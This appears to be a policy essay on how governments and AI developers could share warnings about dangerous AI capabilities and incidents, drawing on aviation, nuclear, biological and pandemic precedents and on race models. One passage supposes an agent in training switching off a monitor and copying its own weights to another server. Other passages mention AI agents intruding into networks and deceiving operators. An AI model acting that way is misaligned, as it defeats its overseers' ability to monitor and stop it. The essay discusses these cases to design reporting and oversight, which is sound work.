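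China favors a UN role. When a journalist asked in September whether the new channel with Washington followed the American preference for narrow safety warnings, a Chinese spokesman replied that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the same spokesman called the dialogue with the United States an "important pathway". Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Given that objection, the United States might accept a mailing list of contact points, but it would not accept an agency with powers over companies.

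### What would other countries receive?

Most countries have no frontier developer, and today they would receive very few warnings. A warning sent through the channel between Washington and Beijing would reach Denmark or Australia only if one of the two governments passed it on. The American clearing house would serve American defenders first. The institute network, founded by nine countries and the European Union, leaves out most of Africa, Latin America and Asia.

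These countries do not need everything the institutes need. A hospital in Peru can do little with a model's scores on hacking tests, but it can install a software update. For many countries, the best result of a capability warning would be a fix that arrives before attacks begin and a short list of which systems to update first. Incidents are different, because the country where the damage happens has to know what is in its network.

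The 1986 nuclear accident convention sensibly requires notice to the states that a release may affect, whether or not they have reactors. Under an AI version, incident notices would go to any country where the agent, the victim or the rented servers are. Communication should also go the other way, since officials in a country without an AI industry may be the first to see something strange and need someone in California or Beijing to ask.

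### Using several recipients together

| Recipient | Speed | Trust | Technical skill | Coverage | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival government** | Minutes, if someone staffs the line | Low | Unknown until it names an office | Two countries | The rival learns whatever the message contains |
| **Clearing house** | Hours to days | Good if it is not a regulator | High, if it can hire | Mainly one country | Good |
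| **Institute network** | Days to weeks, because testing takes time | Good between allies, but governments can cut access | Highest | Ten founding members, without China | Fairly good |
| **International body** | Hours once it exists, years if it needs a treaty | Depends on who runs it | Low at first | Potentially every country | Poor |

These ratings are rough judgements, but sharing a warning more widely does make it harder to keep secret. If each government that receives a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with ten recipients (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 98% with all 193 members of the United Nations. Warnings sent to every government should therefore contain only information that is safe to publish, with sensitive details reserved for a few recipients.

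That suggests layers:

1. The developer tells the victim and its own government at the same time, within hours.
2. That government sends a first notice to every government whose systems or territory are involved, including a rival's.
3. The institutes that can help get the test results and logs.
4. A clearing house gives details of any flaw to the makers and operators of the software.
5. An international body sends every country a short notice without secrets, and later adds the incident to a registry.

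In the imagined Danish case, the shipping company and the American government would receive the warning first, and Denmark and Singapore soon after. If the agent had also scanned a port in Shanghai, the Chinese government would get a message over the new channel. Peru would get a two-sentence notice with a link to the software update.

All the layers depend on the developer first reporting the incident to its government. Suppose the developer reports 60% of serious incidents, and each route from the government to the affected country works 70% of the time. With one route, 42% of incidents reach the affected country (0.6 × 0.7). A second independent route raises that to 55%, and a third to 58%, but no number of routes can raise it above 60%. If the developer reported 90% of incidents, a single route would deliver 63%. These numbers are invented, but they support Lee and Hedlin's view that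 domestic reporting deserves at least as much effort as the channel.

The developer's government is another weak point, because it may prefer not to pass the company's warnings on to foreign governments. The block on British access showed that this can happen between allies. Developers should therefore be free to notify a foreign victim directly, without waiting for permission, and victims should be free to tell their own governments.

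Warnings sent by several routes can also give conflicting accounts of the same event. If Denmark hears from the developer that an intrusion is over and from Washington that it may be continuing, Danish officials will lose time working out which message is newer. Each incident needs one reference number and one office responsible for corrections. For an incident between the United States and China, the two governments would have to name those offices in advance.

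## Would companies and governments report honestly?

A warning regime depends on someone choosing to send the first report, often about their own mistake. A company that thinks only about money will report an incident when:

p × S > C

Here p is the chance that someone will discover a hidden incident, and S is what the company would lose if they did. C is the net cost of reporting, meaning lost business, delays and legal bills, minus any benefits.

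New York's maximum fine for a first violation will be $1 million. Suppose disclosure would cost a developer $50 million in cancelled contracts and a delayed release. Even if discovery were certain, the fine would be only a fiftieth of that cost, so better detection alone could not make disclosure the less expensive choice. At a 10% chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to do so. Of the existing laws, only the European Union's could reach that level, since 3% of turnover is $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in sales.

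But a company caught concealing an incident pays both the fine and the $50 million it was trying to avoid, because the incident becomes public anyway. Customers and courts may also punish it for the concealment. The fine is the only real figure in this table.

| What the company loses if the secret comes out | Total | Reporting pays if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|
| The fine alone | $1 million | Never |
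| The fine and the avoided cost of disclosure | $51 million | 98% |
| The same, plus $100 million in lawsuits and lost customers | $151 million | 33% |
| The same, but with $450 million in lawsuits and lost customers | $501 million | 10% |

Uber's concealment of a data breach shows how large these other losses can be. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million of its riders and drivers. The company paid them $100,000 and kept quiet for a year, until a new chief executive disclosed the theft. It later paid American states $148 million to settle their claims, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. Criminal liability gives individuals a personal reason not to conceal incidents, even when their company could treat a fine as a business expense.

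The risk of lawsuits can also discourage reporting, as Thierer warned, because an injured party could use a report as evidence. Careful companies still have a reason to report. Sean McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one.

Vague reporting rules make it safer for a company to stay silent, because it can argue that an event did not qualify. Wei and Heim describe American carmakers that gave a regulator misleading answers and denied defects, including one that later recalled cars for the fault it had denied. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

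### Making reports cheaper

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

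The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, recounts that the pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive reports. The union proposed NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, funded by the FAA and run by NASA.

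Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others voluntarily send in reports. Two analysts screen each one within five working days and may telephone the reporter for details. Staff remove everything that could identify the reporter, return the slip with their name as proof of filing, and destroy the original report. If a report reveals a hazard, the staff alert whoever can fix it but cannot order anyone to act.

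Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that they broke a rule, but according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* it will not fine them or suspend their licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

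The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA says it now usually receives more than 10,000 a month. By NASA's count, it has received more than 2.3 million reports in total and issued 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. AOPA reports that the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

Immunity can leave a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude better off reporting the mistake than staying silent. But the immunity is valuable only because a controller may have seen the mistake on radar, so even this voluntary system relies partly on outside detection. People also report for reasons other than fear of punishment, since about 42% of reports involve no broken rule.

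NASA runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because these companies compete fiercely and already keep technical details from one another. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. An AI version would probably work best if engineers could report to it without their employer's consent. It would suit near misses better than emergencies, since five working days is far too long when an agent is still active.

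Governments can be punished for reporting honestly. South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus to WHO on 24 November 2021 and announced it publicly the next day. Britain immediately suspended flights from six southern African countries, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed travel restrictions. WHO, which named the variant Omicron on 26 November, advised against such bans. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that "excellent science should be applauded and not punished".

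The bans came too late to keep Omicron out. Dutch laboratories later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December because the variant was already spreading there, and the United States followed at the end of the month. By then southern Africa had lost much of its holiday tourism. The International Health Regulations require governments that impose such restrictions to give WHO their health reasons within 48 hours, but set no penalty for poor reasons.

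South Africa gained little from reporting the Omicron variant promptly, and other countries responded with travel bans. It could not have hidden the variant for long, because laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had sequenced it too. A country that reports an AI incident could face similar treatment if others blocked all its models or cloud services. Because of that risk, its officials will have good reason not to report an incident that no one else is likely to find.

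### Making silence riskier

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Since 1987 its members have instead exchanged yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons work. A record 113 countries, about 60% of the 189 members, filed one in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), and 2025 looked likely to set another record. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), the UN office that collects the declarations, has four staff posts.

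Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *BWC confidence-building measures*, interviewed 53 experts, most of them from national delegations, about the declarations that members of the Biological Weapons Convention are asked to file each year. They found that the declarations had done little to increase confidence that members were obeying the treaty. The declarations are not legally binding, and before 2021 no more than half of the members had filed in any year. The forms also let a government tick "nothing to declare". Nobody is formally responsible for analysing the declarations, and in 2023 only 31 of 104 were public.

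Preparing the declarations still has some value, because ministries that rarely talk to each other have to find out which laboratories their country has. But the declarations contain too little detail to show whether a government is cheating, and the Soviet Union was cheating when they were introduced. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes how Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their weapons programme at the end of 1971, just before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union had removed on-site inspection from the British draft of the treaty.

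The secret came out in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow about the programme as many as 15 times in 1990 and 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents prove that he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 under American pressure, but talks on access to the military laboratories collapsed four years later. The Washington Times (2025) reports that in April 2025 the US government again accused Russia of running an offensive programme. A right to ask questions, like the one in the 1971 nuclear agreement, is much less useful when the other side can lie without consequences.

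Nuclear tests are much harder to hide. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world, and more than 300 of these are operating. Seismic stations detect ground tremors, and underwater microphones pick up explosions at sea. Other stations detect very low-pitched sounds in the air or sample it for radioactive particles and gases. A centre in Vienna collects the data and shares them with all states that have signed the treaty.

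When North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, more than 20 seismic stations recorded it, although the explosion was smaller than one kiloton. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with the test. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force, because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it, but its monitoring stations already operate. Any government planning a test of normal size has to assume that the test will almost certainly be detected, so it would gain very little by staying silent.

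Sensors let other countries prepare even when no one admits responsibility, as no one did for the ruthenium cloud of 2017. No comparable network could detect an AI system deceiving its operators in a data centre, because deception produces no tremor and releases no gas.

### Who could detect a hidden AI incident?

An international warning system for AI would have to rely on people, rather than sensors, to report incidents. Suppose an agent in training at a Californian developer switches off a monitor, copies its own weights to another of the company's servers and runs there for two days before staff notice and stop it. Nobody outside the company is harmed, but other governments would want to know, because their own developers may be training similar agents.

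Victims cannot report this incident, because there are none. They are unreliable even when they exist, as the Medicare intrusion showed.

Cloud providers know who rents their computers and can keep records of how customers use them. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial operation. The methods work best when the company running the model cooperates, and Ansari rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state. Closer monitoring would also intrude on the privacy of ordinary users. In the imagined case, a provider might see an unexplained burst of computing but would have no reason to suspect anything wrong. If the developer owns the data centre, no outside provider is involved. These records are more useful for checking a company's account later than for detecting a problem in the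 first place.

Outside evaluators have a better chance of finding incidents if they can read internal logs. Anthropic found its January intrusion while collecting transcripts for METR, so preparing for an outside review can reveal an incident before the review begins. But these reviews are voluntary, and a company with something to hide could decline. A legal right to sample logs without notice would make evaluators much more effective. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended legal protection for independent evaluators.

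The employees who stopped the agent already know what happened. If 50 people know about the incident and each has a 1% chance of telling a regulator, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If managers restrict the knowledge to five people, it falls to about 5%. Secrecy inside a company therefore weakens any penalty for silence. If disclosure costs $50 million, as in the earlier calculation, the company would have to expect losses of about $125 million from being caught for reporting to be worthwhile when 50 people know, and about $1 billion when only five do.

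Bommasani and colleagues also called for clear whistleblower protections, and California's SB 53 now includes some. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. An engineer might hesitate to rely on this when colleagues have already contained the agent and nobody was hurt. The protection should cover good-faith reports of near misses by any employee or contractor who sees one.

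Intelligence services can intercept messages and recruit insiders without a company's permission. They might well hear about the incident if the laboratory were in a rival country, but they would be slow to warn others because doing so could expose their source. They also have other priorities. The defector arrived almost 18 years after the Soviet weapons programme expanded. American agencies face legal limits on spying on American companies, and an ally caught spying on them would cause a diplomatic row.

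Whistleblowers and evaluators with access to logs are the only promising way to detect an incident that stays inside the laboratory. Both depend on domestic law, and a secret military programme is unlikely to have either.

### Why governments keep quiet

Military secrecy is the hardest obstacle. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, because the truth would have exposed the weapons programme, and Moscow did not acknowledge the military cause until 1992. A government whose military AI agent escaped its limits would have a similar motive to hide it. Most of the reporting laws also exempt military systems in some way.

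Companies and governments may also withhold warnings to protect technical secrets. If a sender warns that a model can break into a certain kind of network, a rival learns how far that sender has got, and perhaps what to build next. The sender might want to exploit the flaw too. Leaving the method out of the notice would reveal less.

Officials also fear blame. Under the Corfu Channel judgment, a government that knows of a danger can be held responsible for failing to warn others, so a careless ministry may avoid finding out. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that would make them look bad. States could agree that giving prompt notice is not an admission of fault. This would protect governments from being punished for reporting, but it should not remove their duty to compensate victims.

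### Is voluntary reporting enough?

People who trust voluntary reporting have good evidence. The companies disclosed about 30 cases in four months of 2026, although the law probably required few of those reports. OpenAI might have expected Hugging Face or the police to identify it, but Anthropic had little reason to fear that its victims would find out. A company that cared only about getting caught would have stayed silent in that position. Most useful reports concern events that no inspector would find. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm. Heavy penalties could make engineers stop recording such incidents, and the regime would then lose reports of near misses without getting more reports of disasters.

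One argument for outside checking is that companies and governments are most likely to hide the worst incidents. Reporting these usually harms them most on balance, so voluntary reports are least reliable where a warning matters most. Companies have so far disclosed incidents that did little damage, which is little evidence of how they would handle one that could end a product or bring criminal charges. Even aviation does not rely on goodwill for serious events. Its immunity for reporting excludes accidents and crimes, airlines must report certain accidents, and a separate agency investigates them. The biological declarations show how unreliable reports can be when governments alone decide what to reveal and nobody checks.

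The second case is stronger for events on the short list that Gomez and colleagues proposed, such as stolen weights. A duty to report those events needs to be backed by a right to examine logs and by penalties that grow with company size. A confidential reporting system like NASA's would suit near misses outside the list.

The United States and China are unlikely to let each other's inspectors read their developers' logs soon. Each government can check its own companies and pass on what it finds, but it would have to trust the other to do the same. Both should therefore assume that the reports they receive will mainly cover incidents they have already noticed or soon would, and should keep watching their own networks for the rest.

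## What happens after a warning is sent?

The people who receive a warning can take useful action, ignore it, or react in a way that speeds up a race or starts a crisis. Much depends on what they agreed to do before it arrived.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. Experts noted that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the news still alarmed cryptographers enough to prompt an emergency review group. Cryptographers knew what to do with the news because they routinely check attacks and replace weak standards, but few other recipients of an AI warning would be so well prepared.

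### Responses agreed in advance

Officials who receive an urgent warning have little time to devise a response. Five responses are realistic for AI, and some are far more burdensome than others.

| Response | Who acts | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patching** | Makers and operators of software | A model can exploit flaws, or an agent has used one | Staff time and some downtime |
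| **Extra safeguards** | The developer | A model has crossed a threshold but is still under control | More computation and slower work |
| **Joint investigation** | The developer and the governments involved | Nobody knows the cause or the intent | Sharing sensitive logs |
| **Delayed release** | The developer | Defenders need time to prepare | Lost sales |
| **Pause in development** | The developer, and perhaps its rivals | No known safeguard is good enough | Lost ground to anyone who continues |

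Patching is useful even if the warning turns out to be wrong, so it can start on weak evidence, while a pause needs much stronger evidence. For joint investigations, the London think tank Chatham House recommends rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries' AI security institutes. Such a team could help an ally such as Denmark, but it would be of little use between the United States and China.

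Some responses also need legal powers. The original version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the US commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to shut them down. Congress has passed neither bill. Chatham House wants governments to write emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions, with courts and transparency rules to prevent misuse. Such powers would be an improvement on what happened in June 2026, when American officials forced Anthropic to take two models offline without a settled procedure.

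Chatham House recommends that countries prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements, which diplomats draft in calm times and leaders adopt when a crisis creates the political will. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft was ready years before enough governments would support it. Such a draft needs a fixed core of obligations, optional parts that negotiators can match to the crisis, and existing bodies to enforce it. For AI, the core might oblige governments to preserve logs, isolate servers and answer questions, and separate annexes might cover cyberattacks and biological weapons.

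An agreement drafted in advance saves months of negotiation, but governments still have to want it. The United States and Russia even signed two memoranda on a joint missile-warning centre, but it never opened.

### Coordinated pausing

The recipient of a warning usually has no duty to do anything about it. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, would create one for AI developers. Their scheme has five steps:

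1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and releasing similar models.
3. Other developers receive notice and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the one that stopped the work.

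Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and hold back related research. They could not restrict access to an open-weight model, so Alaga and Schuett propose that participants keep their frontier weights private.

The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a law. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor especially promising. It would test every company's models in the same way, report bad results and decide when work could resume. Using a third party might also avoid trouble with competition law, which could prohibit rivals from agreeing directly to stop work. Alaga and Schuett leave the legal question open but point out that other industries have won exemptions on matters of public importance.

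Coordinated pausing would give developers less reason to hide a failed test, because a developer loses much less ground when its competitors also stop than when it stops alone. But Alaga and Schuett warn that if several auditors used different tests, a developer that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

Proposals for developers to stop after a warning about another company's model leave two essential terms undefined: how dangerous the capability must be, and how similar a developer's own model must be before it has to stop. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, such a proposal would have required Anthropic and Google to decide which of their own models resembled it, and without test results they could only have guessed.

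### A waiting period before the next model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a delay that would not require proof of danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, safety work would be exempt and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety, but Amodei does not propose specific thresholds.

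Capability may double about every 70 days at the pace METR measured inside Anthropic in November, so the proposed wait would last roughly one doubling. That would give defenders useful time, but it is shorter than the 16 weeks METR took to review Anthropic's claims about automated research. Reviewers would have to work faster, or the agency would have to extend the wait. Progress would also continue during the wait, because staff could keep working with older models.

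Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. If those problems were at all serious, even a short delay can be worthwhile.

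David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the makers of the many small custom models that businesses use cannot. This would be a strong objection to a law covering every model. Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, although a firm trying to become a frontier company would still face the costs.

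Sacks had made a different objection in September, after Amodei first called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission and did not need to suspend competition law and "form a cartel". In the same post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he added that China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. He is partly right, since Anthropic delayed for six weeks on its own, but a longer delay is harder to sustain alone because customers can move to a competitor that did not wait.

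Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi raises the more practical objection that a company could satisfy a legal demand for risk reports and tests without taking either seriously. A waiting period is harder to fake than a risk report if outsiders can see which models a company is using.

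### Which alarms have led to agreements?

Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay appeared on 12 September, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Earlier warnings about nuclear power, disease and the ozone layer had very uneven results.

| Alarm | Circumstances | International result |
|---|---|---|
| **Three Mile Island, 1979** | Negligible release of radiation, no harm abroad | No treaty |
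| **Ozone hole, 1985** | UN framework in place, substitute chemicals on the way | Binding treaty in two years |
| **Chernobyl, 1986** | Fallout across Europe, IAEA able to draft treaties | Two conventions in five months |
| **SARS, 2003** | Rapid spread between countries, WHO in place | Revised health regulations in 2005 |
| **Fukushima, 2011** | Same official severity as Chernobyl, conventions already in force | Non-binding action plan |
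| **Ebola, 2014** | WHO slow to declare an emergency | No new binding agreement |
| **COVID-19, 2020** | Great-power rivalry, disputed origin | Pandemic treaty in 2025, without the United States |

A warning seems more likely to lead governments to act together when there is already an international body that can convene them and draft a text, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments see an advantage in cooperating, and somebody has a workable solution ready.

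The ozone case shows how much the last two matter. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Industry lobbied successfully against regulation for about ten years. By the time scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the UN's environment programme had prepared the ground for a treaty. The manufacturer DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and came to support regulation, as did the Reagan administration. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it has since eliminated about 98% of the harmful chemicals.

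A capability warning is more like the 1974 prediction that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer than the 1985 discovery of the ozone hole, because it describes harm that has not happened yet. Governments may therefore neglect it until an incident makes the danger visible.

A warning that produces no treaty can still be useful later. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. When Chernobyl created demand for something similar worldwide, the industry copied the institute's model.

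These cases are weak evidence for a general rule. They are famous, well-documented events, and nobody has counted the alarms that officials forgot. Favourable conditions are also easy to find once we know that an agreement succeeded. Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, far more than seven cases can test. There are also exceptions. Governments agreed a pandemic treaty while still disputing where the virus came from. Chatham House thinks that dispute damaged the basis for a better response next time. Fukushima may have produced no convention partly because Chernobyl already had.

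The AI intrusions of 2026 met some of the conditions. The developers admitted responsibility in several cases, which established the cause, and at least one intrusion crossed a border. But the damage was small, no international body was ready to draft a treaty, and the leading governments did not agree on a solution. The United States and China promised a channel for communicating about incidents, which is about as much as one would expect from the earlier cases.

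Recipients may also neglect a warning because the change it describes is gradual. In experiments on climate change, Rachit Dubey and colleagues found that people saw more urgency in a record of whether a lake had frozen each winter than in a graph of rising temperatures. AI capability also rises gradually from one model to the next, so a notice that a model has crossed an agreed threshold may get more attention than a test score slightly higher than the last.

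### Could a warning speed up the race?

A government that pays attention to a warning may respond by trying to overtake the sender. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how information about rivals can make a race more dangerous.

Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

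A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2 turn out to have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3. The outcome depends on what the teams know.

- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** Each expects to win half the time. If a team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by 0.005. But the cut also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which costs 0.005. The team gains nothing, so both stay completely safe and the risk is 0%.
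- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A weak team can win only by taking risks, and a stronger team has to allow for that. In equilibrium each sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.75, so the risk is 25%.
- **Each team knows both capabilities.** The weaker team sees that it could win by cutting a little more safety than its rival, so the stronger team cuts too. This continues until the weaker team has no precautions left to give up. The stronger team can then keep only as much safety as its lead, which is 0.2, and the risk is 80%.

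The same formulas give the average risk over all possible capabilities:

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability µ | No information | Own capability only | Both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but a government cannot easily choose it because developers test their own models and so know at least their own capabilities. The practical choice is between the last two columns, and which of them is safer varies by row. When enmity is lower and cutting corners matters more to winning, sharing information reduces the risk from 56% to 42%.

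The size of the lead also matters. If the capabilities were 1.8 and 0.6, a leader that knew both could choose complete safety, while one that knew only its own would accept a 10% risk. A warning is therefore most dangerous when it reveals that the race is close. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that a government may also take more risks once it learns it is losing, though an idealised experiment is only modest evidence of what governments would do.

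### When information makes stopping easier

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single contest in which teams cannot agree to stop. They acknowledge that trust might make an agreement possible, and that secrecy can get in the way of building it. Later models relax some of their assumptions. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) examined how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

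*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other and decide when to stop developing a technology. Development makes each firm more profitable but raises the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it has already built. Once the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop, but only if the other stops too.

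If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where the proportional gain in profit from continuing after the rival has stopped no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. For example, if another month of work would raise profits by 2% but carry a 3% risk of disaster, a firm would stop, knowing that its rival would see this and stop too.

The result changes if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops may then lose ground for months before its rival responds, so both may keep going until a disaster happens. If the firms distrust each other, each thinking its rival is likely to be reckless and never stop, both keep racing regardless. Fudenberg and Koh also find that when trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Early stopping works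 again only when detection becomes fast enough.

The two models give different results mainly because they concern different information. Armstrong and colleagues consider what happens when teams learn how capable their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens when firms learn whether their rivals have stopped. A warning that only describes a capability gives the recipient the first kind of information, which is the more dangerous. The sender could reduce the danger by also saying what it is doing about the capability, such as holding back a training run, and by letting the recipient check. Checking is difficult in practice because companies often keep their best models private. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a delay before rivals can observe a firm's internal progress.

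Incident reports should be safer to share. If a report shows that an agent ignored evidence that its targets were real, every developer learns that the technology is riskier than they thought, but learns little about who is ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the report raises the expected risk of continuing, which is a reason to stop sooner. The exception is an incident that reveals a new ability, such as a successful attack on a well-defended network.

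These models leave out much, including voters, allies and the possibility that a leader does not believe in the disaster. President Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" two days after Amodei's September essay, WLRN reports. At the end of the Washington summit that month, he explained why he would not open American technology to China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more and ruled out "putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

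In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that far ahead could be careful and still stay ahead. Trump drew the opposite conclusion, that the way to protect the lead was to move fast. But at the same summit he approved a channel for AI incidents. That fits the distinction between incident warnings and capability warnings, since a government can report an accident without revealing how its best models work. Capability warnings will be much harder to negotiate while either side believes that secrecy protects its lead.

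### When a warning looks like something else

Even an accurate warning can start a crisis if the recipient misreads the sender's motive. If the United States told China that an American model can take control of a hospital network, Chinese officials could take this as a threat. Companies sometimes disclose progress to show strength or push competitors out of a race, as *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) notes, and a government might do the same. The sender can make the warning less threatening by including advice that helps the recipient defend itself.

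The government that receives an incident notice could suspect a cover story. If an American AI agent entered the network of a port in Shanghai, Washington would call it an accident whether or not it was one, so Chinese officials would want evidence before they believed it.

A capability warning might also lead to sabotage. A government that fears its rival is about to gain a lasting advantage has a motive to damage the project or steal the model while it still can. The hypothetical capability warning about a hospital network gave the number of data centres holding the model's weights. An allied institute might need that number to assess security, but a rival does not, so the version for Beijing should leave it out.

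After repeated false alarms, officials may stop preparing for disasters. A mistaken warning wastes little if, for example, hospitals respond only by installing software updates they needed anyway. When a warning proves wrong, the sender should explain the error so that recipients can judge how much to trust the next one.

These risks are a reason to write messages carefully, but silence can be misread too. Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile because nobody had passed them the launch notice. A simple calculation shows why an explanation can help even when the recipient suspects a lie.

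Suppose Chinese officials believe that one in five intrusions like the one in Shanghai is deliberate. They expect an American explanation within hours after 90% of genuine accidents, and a false one after 60% of deliberate attacks. By Bayes' rule, which combines an initial estimate with new evidence, an explanation would lower their estimate of the chance that the Shanghai intrusion was deliberate from 20% to 14%. If no explanation came within hours, their estimate would rise to 50%.

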